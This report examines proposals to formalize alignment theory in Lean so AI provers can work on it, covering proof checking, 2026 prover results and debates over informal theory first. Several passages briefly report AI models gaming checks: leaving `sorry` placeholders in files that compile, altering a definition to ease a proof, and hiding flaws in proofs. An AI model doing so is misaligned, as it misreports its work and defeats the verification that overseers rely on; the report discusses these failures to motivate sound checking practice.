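# Making alignment theory machine-checkable so that AI provers can extend it

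## What a proof assistant checks, and which theories are in question

Alignment theory is mathematical work on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Most of it is written in ordinary mathematical prose, in papers and long blog posts, and another person usually checks a proof by reading it carefully. A proof assistant is software that does part of this checking. A mathematician writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step of every proof. Some researchers want to translate the definitions and open questions of alignment theory into such a language so that AI systems that prove theorems can work on them.

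Proof assistants are much older than the AI systems that now use them. Work on one called Coq began in 1984, and in 2005 mathematicians used it to formalize the proof of the four color theorem, as Asterisk's *automating math* recounts. Lean started in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians adopted it later, and most current AI work on formal mathematics uses it.

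### A definition, a statement and a proof

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture, define an odd number in one line:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
```

Here `odd` takes a natural number n and returns a proposition, namely that some k exists for which n equals 2k + 1. The line asserts nothing about any particular number. A statement about the number 3 can follow, with a placeholder where the proof should go:

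```
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := sorry
```

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`. The word `sorry` marks the proof as missing. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and later theorems can cite `three_is_odd` as though someone had proved it. To finish the job, someone replaces the placeholder:

```
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The 1 is the value of k, and `by decide` runs a small procedure that confirms by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If you replace the 1 with a 2, Lean rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Lean's creator, de Moura, demonstrates this mistake in his talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026).

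Lean's kernel decides whether a proof is valid. Lean treats every proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. To check a proof, the kernel checks that an expression has the type its author gave for it, which a small program can do mechanically. The reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count, and independent checkers (one in Rust, one in Lean itself) can recheck the same proof.

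Everything outside the kernel only proposes proofs, including `decide`, the larger search procedures that Lean users call tactics, and a language model writing code. None of these has to be reliable, because the kernel rejects bad steps. Proof assistants therefore suit AI well, since a model that tries a thousand wrong arguments wastes only computing time. However, a model asked to produce a file that compiles may leave a `sorry` somewhere in it, and Freer and Subramanian warn that language models do find workarounds of this sort. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists everything a theorem takes for granted, including any leftover `sorry`.

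### What the kernel can judge

A formal file contains definitions, statements and proofs. The kernel checks that each proof establishes its statement. For definitions and statements, it checks only that they are well formed, for instance that `odd` is applied to a number and not a list. It cannot check that the definition of `odd` matches the usual meaning of an odd number.

Suppose a typo had changed the multiplication sign to a plus, so that the definition read n = 2 + k + 1. The theorem `three_is_odd` would still have a valid proof, with k = 0, but 4 would now count as odd (take k = 1) and 1 would not. The kernel would accept both the definition and the proof. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk and assign it to human reviewers. Reviewing this definition is easy because it is one line long and everyone knows what an odd number is. The definitions in alignment theory are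 longer and newer, and far fewer people could tell whether they are correct.

Because a formal statement can be written separately from its proof, one person can pose a question and another can answer it. With a tool called Comparator, someone writes a challenge file of definitions and statements with a `sorry` for each missing piece, a solver (human or AI) fills in the gaps, and Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the statements in the challenge file. A formal list of open questions in alignment theory would in practice be a set of these files. Whoever writes them has to get the definitions right without help from the kernel.

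### Mathlib, and why definitions pile up

The definition of `odd` uses natural numbers, addition and multiplication, all of which come with Lean. De Moura's talk includes the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so 2k² + 2k serves as the new k. Lean can't check this proof until someone has defined `odd`. More advanced theorems also depend on earlier definitions. A theorem about expected values, for example, needs probability measures, which need real numbers and limits, and someone must define all of these in Lean first.

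Most of them are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, where human reviewers check new additions. In March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. Because the library is shared, two strangers can prove theorems about the same definition of the real numbers, and a third person can combine their results. Sharing also makes repairs manageable. When someone changes a definition and rebuilds the library, Lean flags the later results whose proofs now fail, and according to de Moura, people don't need to recheck the parts that still pass. In the example above, correcting the plus back to a multiplication sign would break the proof that used k = 0, and Lean would flag that line.

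A definition missing from the library can take more work than the theorem that needs it, and it may depend on other things that are also missing. Freer and Subramanian give the example of de Finetti's theorem, a classical result about random sequences whose order carries no information. Its formalization took more than 43,000 lines of Lean, and most of the effort went into measure theory that Mathlib did not have. They also judge Lean to be behind two other proof assistants in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. Both areas matter here because logical induction draws on probability and on limits to computing time. De Moura estimated in May 2026 that Mathlib was fewer than 1,000 definitions short of full coverage of modern research mathematics. Concepts specific to alignment theory would presumably add to that number.

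### What AI provers can do in December 2026

In this report, an AI prover is an AI system that finds proofs, especially ones that a proof assistant accepts. Autoformalization is a separate skill, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Hansen (2026) points out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that checking the translation is easy once it exists. The hard part is making the translation faithful, so that the formal text means what the original meant.

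Both skills have improved quickly. Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic completed a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which "hardly caused a stir," according to a post on Computational Complexity. The same post compares Lean to Python, because AI generates both and people no longer need to write either by hand. Unformalized mathematics has sped up too. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) describe using AI agents to write a paper in three weeks that would normally have taken them months. Their field, the theory of machine learning, is close to that of alignment researchers.

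The provers' own results are more striking. OpenAI had released ten results with Lean formalizations by the start of August (Willison, 2026), and larger results followed.

On September 8 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result came with a formal check in Lean. OpenAI's version allows an outside force on the fluid. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved blowup without an outside force, and their proof also came with a Lean formalization.

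In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, gives the precise statement that it is NP-hard to tell systems in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from systems in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

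On November 24 OpenAI followed with a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

The kernel often accepted these proofs before people understood them. The day after the Unique Games release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate and that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. An extreme case is the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge produced in November with an internal AI model. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,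 describes it as enormous and as existing only in Lean. A person can realistically read only the definitions and the final statement of a proof like this.

Even for matrix multiplication, someone has to choose what the formal statement covers. The Lean statement covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the written theorem also allows division. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, considers this difference small for the exponent and calls the formal statement short and readable.

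It can be short because mathematicians agreed long ago on what a matrix product is and how to count operations. The other famous problems also relied on definitions that were already settled. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers has a similar entry requirement, that a problem can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. Much of alignment theory would be hard to state this way.

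### The four theories

Researchers who want alignment theory in Lean most often name logical induction, infra-Bayesianism, parts of decision theory, and learning theory. The first three belong to agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that asks what agents, beliefs, goals and good decisions are. Learning theory is an established field in computer science and statistics that alignment researchers borrow from.

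Logical induction is a theory of how a computable reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Textbook probability theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Alignment researchers care about logical induction because an AI system that reasons about its own code, or about a more capable successor, will face questions that have definite answers it cannot compute in time.

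Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. An ordinary Bayesian learner has its standard guarantees only if one of its hypotheses is correct, which is a demanding condition for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Infra-Bayesianism replaces single probability distributions with credal sets, which are closed convex sets of distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set. The hope is to get guarantees that still hold when an AI system's picture of the world is incomplete.

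Decision theory studies which choice is best given what an agent believes and wants. Its main schools agree on everyday cases but disagree when someone can predict the agent's choice, or when copies of the agent face the same choice. Software can be copied and inspected, so AI systems may routinely face these situations, which philosophers treat as thought experiments.

Learning theory studies how much data and computation a learner needs to perform well on cases it has not seen. Its results typically bound the learner's error, or the total loss it accumulates while learning. Alignment researchers would like similar bounds for questions such as whether a system that behaved well in training will keep doing so elsewhere, and whether it can learn what people want by watching what they do.

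### The proposal and three answers

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an essay from the months after OpenAI announced its o3 model, proposes that theorists agree on formal definitions of the quantities they study and state their questions in those terms, without stopping to formalize proofs of theorems they already have. It also recommends that each researcher prepare a question bank of 100 to 1,000 precise questions to give to an AI prover as soon as a good enough one appears.

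One view is that researchers should formalize alignment theory now, because provers have become very strong but can't help with the theory until someone writes down what to prove. Other researchers would develop the informal theory first, because they think the central concepts are still changing and a flawless formalization of the wrong concept would be of little use. A third view is that researchers should wait, because AI can already translate mathematical prose into Lean and is improving, so work that takes a theorist months today may soon take almost no human effort.

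## The case for writing down definitions and questions now

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a December 2024 post by lunatic_at_large, argues that fast AI progress could help theory more than any other kind of alignment research. Many people in AI safety thought theory would pay off only if powerful AI was still a long way off. Lunatic_at_large was then an undergraduate mathematics major at Carnegie Mellon University working on AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.

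Labs train provers with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. For most tasks someone has to judge success, which is slow, and a model can learn to please the judge without doing the task. Lean's kernel checks proofs quickly, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds. The student therefore expected proving to improve faster than other AI abilities, and there were already signs of this. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and o3 had just made a large jump on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

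With a good enough prover, theorists would be short of precise problems rather than people who can solve them. The student imagined being able to query "superstar PhD students" on demand, during a period when AI was still poor at planning long projects by itself. Theorists with no questions ready would waste part of that period.

The student also insisted that only machine-checked proofs should count. Models at the time tended to hide or play down the flaws in a proof when they couldn't solve the whole problem, and better models would presumably hide them better. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) makes a similar case using Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is hundreds of pages long and few people could audit it, but the statement is short enough for a person to check.

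Agreeing on definitions takes time but doesn't require a prover, so theorists could do it in advance. The requests are therefore for shared formal definitions and question banks, with proofs of known theorems left for later. The student thought that without a question bank, once an "AlphaProof 2.0" was released, people would lose a week or two thinking of what to ask it.

### Two to three months

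The student gave theorists two to three months to prepare, until around March 2025. A commenter who liked the proposal thought the period could easily last several years, because there was little evidence that the new models' gains extended beyond mathematics and code.

The forecast of March 2025 was more than a year too early, but "several years" would have been too long. Lean provers such as Aristotle and Seed-Prover reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in summer 2025, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on a Google DeepMind collection of Lean problem statements. Olympiad problems have known solutions, however, and the student wanted help with open questions. In 2026 DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus tried all 353 of Paul Erdős's problems then in the collection and resolved nine, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Navier–Stokes result came that September, about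 twenty months after the post.

The student was right that provers would become this good, but less accurate in predicting that planning would lag behind. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that by May 2026 AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. AI systems that can manage long projects can also draft definitions and propose questions, which the student expected to remain human work.

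### Why the student's own project stalled

After writing the post, the student spent a few weeks learning Lean and tried to start the work. But Lean users had not formalized most of the objects in the questions, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone). *lunatic_at_large's Shortform* observed that Mathlib had almost no game theory, so the student would have had no way to check a model's proofs about debate, even if the model reasoned perfectly.

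When a reader asked what the question bank looked like, the student replied that it didn't exist because there was no language for asking the questions. Building that language soon became too large a project for one person, and the winter break ended.

This supports the claim that definitions take time, but it also shows that the student had misjudged what was missing. The post is about the vocabulary of alignment theory, but the project got stuck on ordinary game theory and computer science, which many people outside alignment also want in Lean. Some of them have since written it. *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, a public library, defines Nash equilibrium once for a general kind of finite game and carries the definition over to more specific kinds, including multi-agent influence diagrams, which are networks of chance events and players' decisions. It also contains a proof that every finite game has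 an equilibrium in which players may randomize.

Computer science now has a shared library called CSLib. The argument for it in *CSLib* (2026) resembles the student's: AI already proves theorems at a superhuman level in pure mathematics, but nobody can apply that ability to programs in general without a comprehensive language for stating what a program should do.

One piece of debate theory was already in Lean before the student started. In November 2023, Irving announced a Lean proof of a fairly simple theorem about debate (*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*) and said the basic setting was now in place for anyone who wanted to formalize follow-up results.

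### A method for writing the statements

In 2026, a mathematician with some Lean experience posted a proposal that is more modest in scope on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, asking for between $7,000 and $30,000. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* lists possible sources, including Vanessa Kosoy's work and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's older work on logical induction. It sets out the following procedure for each theorem or conjecture.

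1. The mathematician writes a condensed article in ordinary mathematical language. It keeps the definitions and the statement and drops the proofs, intermediate lemmas and intuitions. Brief notes record any differences from the source.
2. The mathematician writes a Lean target file by hand that follows the condensed article, with `sorry` in place of every proof that isn't trivial.
3. The target file also gets sanity-check lemmas, which are simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right.
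4. AI systems write most of the proofs, in a separate solution file.
5. Comparator checks that the solution file proves what the target file asked for.

A sanity-check lemma can expose an error in a definition, such as that of an odd number. Suppose the target file contains the mistyped version, n = 2 + k + 1, along with a lemma that 4 is not odd. Under the mistyped definition 4 is odd, so no prover can prove the lemma, and someone will look for the reason. A lemma that 3 is odd would not have exposed the error, because it holds under both versions, so whoever writes the checks has to guess where a definition might go wrong.

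Under this procedure, the mathematician can even leave a definition blank, provided that other statements in the file determine its meaning. For example, the file could leave the greatest common divisor of two numbers undefined but require that it divide both numbers and that every other common divisor divide it. The solver could then choose how to compute it.

To trust a result, a reader then has to read the condensed article and the target file and run Comparator, but doesn't have to read the machine-written proofs. This saves a lot of reading when the statement is short compared with the proof, which is where the proposer says hand-written statements are useful.

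If time allowed, the proposer would also try publishing Lean challenges and paying a bounty to anyone whose solution passes Comparator. The same steps could test an AI system's claim to have made mathematical progress. The AI would describe its result informally, a person would formalize the description by hand, and AI systems would have to prove the formal version.

The proposer insists on writing by hand after seeing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and knowing of no tool that checks statements as robustly as the kernel checks proofs. Other projects have settled for having people check what machines write. People wrote the early entries in Formal Conjectures entirely by hand, but most recent contributors use AI tools, and a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the subject must approve each entry. I think reviewed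 drafts will probably prevail because they take less work, though a reviewer who starts from a plausible draft may miss an error that someone writing from scratch would not have made.

### How much to write down

People who favor formalizing now may mean writing only definitions, writing definitions along with statements of theorems and open questions, or building a whole library with proofs.

Definitions alone would have been enough to get the student's project moving. They take the least work but are also the easiest to get wrong without noticing, because nobody has yet tried to prove anything with them. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it is "notoriously difficult" to formalize a problem correctly without also supplying a proof. To compensate, the collection includes 2,752 small tests and basic facts about the definitions, which make up more than a third of its entries.

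Adding statements gives a prover something to work on, and there is good evidence for this in ordinary mathematics. Formal Conjectures holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems, plus 251 files of supporting definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, the collection already had a Lean statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof based on that statement confirmed the result. OpenAI's Lean formalization of its Navier–Stokes theorem also used the collection's statement, changing only details such as notation and imports. Because people had written and reviewed these statements before there was a proof, nobody could have adjusted them to fit one.

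Formal statements can also be reused, without rewriting, when better models arrive. DeepMind's researchers had an AI agent translate 492 open conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, and resolved 44 of them with AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) then tested general-purpose language models on the same files, with simple tools and a limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, and its successful attempts cost about $10 on average. With a limit of $200, the best model resolved 44 of a random sample of 100.

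A theorist with a finished target file wouldn't need to set up a prover. *Eureka* (2026) is a public service that accepts Lean statements containing `sorry` and returns completed files after a Comparator check. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, it costs 17 cents per problem, counting failed attempts.

These successes may not carry over fully to alignment theory. The sequence conjectures are easy to state correctly because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, while a conjecture about logical inductors would require much more setup. Adamczewski also thinks most of the sequence conjectures had received little attention before.

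The student advised against the largest version of the idea, a library with proofs, and later events have supported that advice. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a multi-year grant. Claude then completed the project in eleven days and produced about fourteen million lines of Lean, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A theorist who spent 2025 typing known proofs into Lean would have been doing work that machines were about to do very quickly. Proofs of known theorems are still useful as tests, since a definition that makes an established theorem false is probably wrong, but AI provers can now supply many of these proofs.

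On this evidence, the middle version looks best to me. The statements give provers something to work on, and they expose bad definitions sooner than writing definitions alone would.

### A question bank in ordinary mathematical language

Alignment researchers have collected open problems before. In *contributing to an open problems list* (July 2025), Kumar asked for submissions to a list for an alignment theory conference. The MAIS (Math for AI Safety) repository, which the mathematician Lionel Levine opened in September 2026, is closest to the question bank the student wanted. It started with more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas, written in ordinary mathematical language.

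AI systems wrote most of it. One night in July, while Levine slept, Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the start of the repository's master list.

The part of the plan that was supposed to take each researcher some preparation took one night. That weakens the case for stockpiling questions early, at least if any well-posed question will do. It weakens the case less if the questions need to be good, because "plausible relevance" is a low bar and a model applied it.

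While checking one problem for the audit, Sol found a gap in a proof that Andrew Critch had published in a logic journal in 2019. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a Lean proof. The student worried about hidden gaps in AI-written proofs, but this gap was in a human proof and had gone uncorrected for seven years.

The problem Sol was checking is now MAIS-01. It concerns programs that can read each other's source code and that each cooperate if they can prove the other will. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", then it also proves P. This implies that two such programs cooperate. A real program can search only proofs up to some length, so Levine asks how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of "if P is provable, then P".

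To state this in Lean, someone must choose a formal system and a way of encoding its proofs as numbers, and define what it means to have a proof of at most k symbols. The request to "determine" the extra length is also too vague. A solver could define the answer as "the smallest length that works", and the kernel would accept a proof that this is correct, though nobody would have learned anything. Asking whether the length grows polynomially avoids this problem, because the answer is yes or no.

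Other MAIS problems are further from being formalized in Lean. MAIS-07 concerns networks that learn in stages, with long plateaus between drops in error. Levine wants a quantity that describes the geometry around each plateau, but the usual one makes sense only at a minimum of the error, and the plateaus are not at minima. Part of the task is to find the right replacement. A target file can leave a definition blank if other statements determine it, but nobody knows yet what those statements should be for this replacement.

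MAIS therefore supplies the list the student asked for, but not the shared formal definitions. Some checking happens afterwards in the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection of Lean proofs that includes verdicts on solutions submitted to MAIS problems.

### An open question that AI agents answered

The clearest success so far began with a question in an ordinary paper. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, has been looking for efficient ways to predict a sequence with a guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes. The limit depends on the length of the sequence's shortest description, and Kosoy studied two kinds of description.

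One kind of description builds a sequence by interleaving shorter ones, as abc and 123 interleave to give a1b2c3. The other kind copies letters between evenly spaced positions. For example, a single rule could copy the letters at positions 1, 3 and 5 to positions 10, 13 and 16. Kosoy had a fast predictor that makes few mistakes on sequences with short copying descriptions. If copying descriptions were never much longer than interleaving ones, the predictor would also have a good guarantee on sequences with short interleaving descriptions. Kosoy proved that, for sequences of n letters, copying descriptions are longer by a factor of at most about n^(1/3), and asked whether this was the best possible bound.

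Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, proves that the exponent can be lowered from 1/3 to 1/4, but no further. For a sequence of a million letters, ignoring constants, this lowers the factor from 100 to about 32. This approach therefore cannot give a good guarantee for interleaving.

AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper, and wrote the Lean formalization, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewing each other's work. Mayer chose the questions, edited the text, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The formalization covers every new definition and proof step in the paper, except some comparisons that rest on other people's results.

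This is very close to what the student had in mind, except that Kosoy's question wasn't in Lean. It was a precise question about finite sequences, evenly spaced positions and finite graphs, so the agents could write the formal version themselves and a person could check it. The case supports posing exact questions early, but it gives no reason to think theorists must also translate them into Lean in advance. Advance translation might matter more for logical induction or infra-Bayesianism, where a single question can rest on many specialized definitions and a mistake in any of them would be harder to spot.

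## The case for doing the informal theory first

AI agents could settle Kosoy's question about copying and interleaving because Kosoy had already turned a broad aim, good prediction with limited computing power, into an exact question about finite sequences. Some researchers think most of alignment theory is far from that stage. They think the field has too few concepts, and that software for finding or checking proofs does little to supply more.

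Even the mathematician whose Manifund proposal sought money to formalize alignment theory concedes that the field needs good definitions and conjectures more than people to solve conjectures, and that it is still in a "pre-formalization stage". For example, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system, so nobody can write down the theorem that people would most like to prove. The mathematician still expects the skills and tools to be useful later, when people must decide whether to trust mathematics from much more capable AI systems. That is a reason to practice formalization, but practicing on another subject would work almost as well.

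### A field still looking for its definitions

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes a field that studies real agents almost entirely through mathematics and is "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". Altair takes the theory of computation as a model. Alan Turing, trying to understand what computing is, found a definition that fitted so well that later researchers could prove theorems about computation without checking them against real machines. Agent foundations has no comparable definition of an agent. If the field needs to find one first, AI provers will mostly help the researchers who come afterwards.

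A reply under Altair's post objects that computation may be a rare case, because many intuitive ideas have never had a clean formal definition and Altair has no evidence yet that agency will turn out better. The critic, an outsider to AI safety, wants theorists to test their ideas on humans and on current AI models, which are at least partly agents. Another commenter answers with a list of concepts that began as pure thought, including Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The two disagree about whether the field needs experiments or more thinking, but producing proofs faster would not meet either need.

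People have tried before to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians. In the 2026 forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter recalled that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work in agent foundations, was telling people that alignment was more of a math problem than a programming problem. MIRI tried to break it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy, but later mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. A commenter who had left the field a couple of years earlier doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the important parts, because those parts require people to spend years on a question without resolving it. If that is right, a question bank will collect the least important parts of the problem.

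Someone else in the thread thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard. Agent foundations has involved proofs about programs from the beginning, and programs are so varied that researchers can prove little about them except in special cases with enough structure. Since the results of autumn 2026, it is riskier to call a well-defined problem too hard, but the objection that a problem is ill-defined is as serious as before.

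### Understanding a proof and having one

*Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* (February 16, 2023) is mainly about proving that an AI system is safe. Quinn Dougherty, who wrote it after four years of working with proof assistants, calls this a trick that never works. One reason is that people cannot express what they care about in the language a proof assistant needs. A computer requires more precision than mathematicians do, and even their standards are hard to meet.

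In a comment under the post, Dougherty was "bearish" about a different idea, that proof assistants would help agent foundations researchers make progress or teach. Dougherty contrasted Kevin Buzzard, who wants to put everything that mathematics departments do into Lean, with Terence Tao, who has written about the understanding that lets a mathematician read a proof with typos and know which typos matter. Dougherty thought that people in agent foundations cared more about Tao's kind of understanding than about certified proofs.

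The post illustrates the difference with an alien who sends a one-gigabyte Coq file that proves the Riemann hypothesis. Dougherty advised readers not to feel obliged to believe it. Something close to this has since happened with Alpöge's Lean-only proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and on the question of truth, the advice now looks wrong. The statement is old and familiar, the kernel accepted the proof, and the hypothesis is now a theorem. Mathematicians had also spent more than a century deriving results that depended on it, so just knowing that it was true was very useful to them. Few results in agent foundations depend on an unproved conjecture in this way. Researchers in the field mostly want to know why an agent would behave in a certain way, and a proof that nobody can read doesn't help them much with that.

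One reader suggested formalizing current alignment proposals and their implicit assumptions so that newcomers could compare them. Dougherty replied that in a field this young, most of the work happens before assumptions are made explicit. Formalization starts once someone has accepted an assumption as a premise, and formal methods don't test premises. The reader thought that listing the premises would still be useful. A table could show which assumptions each proposal needs, and researchers would make progress by replacing a sweeping one, such as "self-supervised learning does not produce strategic behavior", with something better grounded. This is a good answer, though a table in plain English would provide most of the benefit.

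Dougherty has since become more optimistic about provers. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 post, predicts "very superhuman" AI proof-writing and recommends using it to harden critical software against attack. It describes this work as long hours of engineering that are "probably not conceptually very interesting" for AI safety.

### Resolution's plan

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment, launched the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. Geoffrey Irving leads the organization, which aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Irving announced the Lean proof about debate in 2023, so he knows what a proof assistant can do, but Resolution's near-term plan is to have the best available AI models do informal mathematics and run experiments.

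Resolution's founders explain in their launch statement that research takes more than proving clearly stated theorems. Someone has to judge which theorems are worth proving, and choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They think AI models do not yet judge these things as well as the best human researchers do. They also expect their work to differ from the successes on Erdős's problems, where people built an automatic system and ran it on a large set of well-defined questions. At Resolution, people and models would go back and forth to gradually build one large object, as programmers do with a coding agent. A question bank suits the Erdős style of work much better than it suits Resolution's.

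Resolution's founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. If they mean this at all literally, making a pseudo-proof fully rigorous multiplies its value by a fairly small number. They also say their theories will be simplified pictures of real AI systems, so an experiment could always add confidence, even to a formal proof. For instance, Resolution hopes to show that the chance of unsafe behavior under a given training method becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Such a theorem would rest on assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy exactly, and Lean can check the derivation but not whether the assumptions hold.

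People miss errors in informal mathematics. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other and to test theory against experiment, but it still expects some mistakes to be very hard to catch. The gap in Critch's proof went uncorrected for seven years, and a group that produces informal arguments at machine speed could accumulate many such gaps. A kernel would catch them, at least in the parts of the work that someone had managed to state precisely.

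Resolution also has an Agent Foundations team, whose members include Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, the first author of the paper that introduced logical induction. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team and try to create new theory for understanding minds. Their current projects concern trust and legitimacy, what concepts are, and better foundations for game theory. The game theory project shows how formalizing a theory can conflict with developing it. Lean's new game theory library defines Nash equilibrium once and builds on it. That makes sense for an established theory, but a team reconsidering the foundations may want a different starting point.

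The team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research, but Gillen says it isn't clear how much this will help. In a March 2026 thread, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher reported that a colleague tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. According to the researcher, the models were good at finding known facts and occasionally combined a few of them into a proof, but were almost always useless on anything novel. A later reply said it was too early to judge Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. These reports come from very few people and are already dated. AI agents did invent new constructions when they answered Kosoy's question, but that question specified exactly what a construction had to achieve.

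Doing the informal theory first also takes time. Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two could accept this section's claims about concepts and still prefer to formalize whatever is ready.

### Counterlogicals, a question nobody can state yet

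Decision theory contains a good example of a missing concept. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical, deterministic programs that know they are identical and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Under causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, each program treats the other's action as fixed. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 2p points on average, and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by one point whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1. But identical programs must act alike, so they can only get 2 points each or 1 point each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the programs should cooperate, although many decision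 theorists defend defecting even here.

This reasoning becomes a general method only if a program can work out what would happen under each action it might take. But a deterministic program has only one possible output, which is a mathematical fact about its code. If the program defects, "this program cooperates" is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. A counterlogical is a claim about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

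Ordinary logic is no use for this, because a false statement implies everything. Lean accepts the following proof that if 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 = 8:

```
example (h : 2 + 2 = 5) : 7 = 8 := absurd h (by decide)
```

In the same way, Lean would accept both a proof that the program gets 2 points if it cooperates and a proof that it gets a million points if it cooperates. Probability theory fails differently, because a reasoner who is certain that the program defects gives cooperation a probability of zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

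*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls the missing piece a "true operator". The theory needs this operator to take a logical sentence and adjust an agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which the sentence is true. An agent could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false. The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, but the operator still has no agreed definition. An agent would also need to know which parts of the world depend on the output of the same function, as the two programs' actions do. The paper describes learning this from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

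Someone could declare the operator in Lean today with a `sorry` for its definition, but nobody knows which other statements should determine its meaning. Take a program that plays against its twin and cooperates only if 7 × 8 is more than 60. Since 7 × 8 is 56, it defects. Suppose that it cooperated. Perhaps 7 × 8 is more than 60 in the imagined case, but then every other calculation that uses 7 × 8 changes, including ones that have nothing to do with the game. Or perhaps 7 × 8 is still 56 and the program has broken its rule. Then there is no reason to think its twin would also break the rule, so the argument for cooperating fails.

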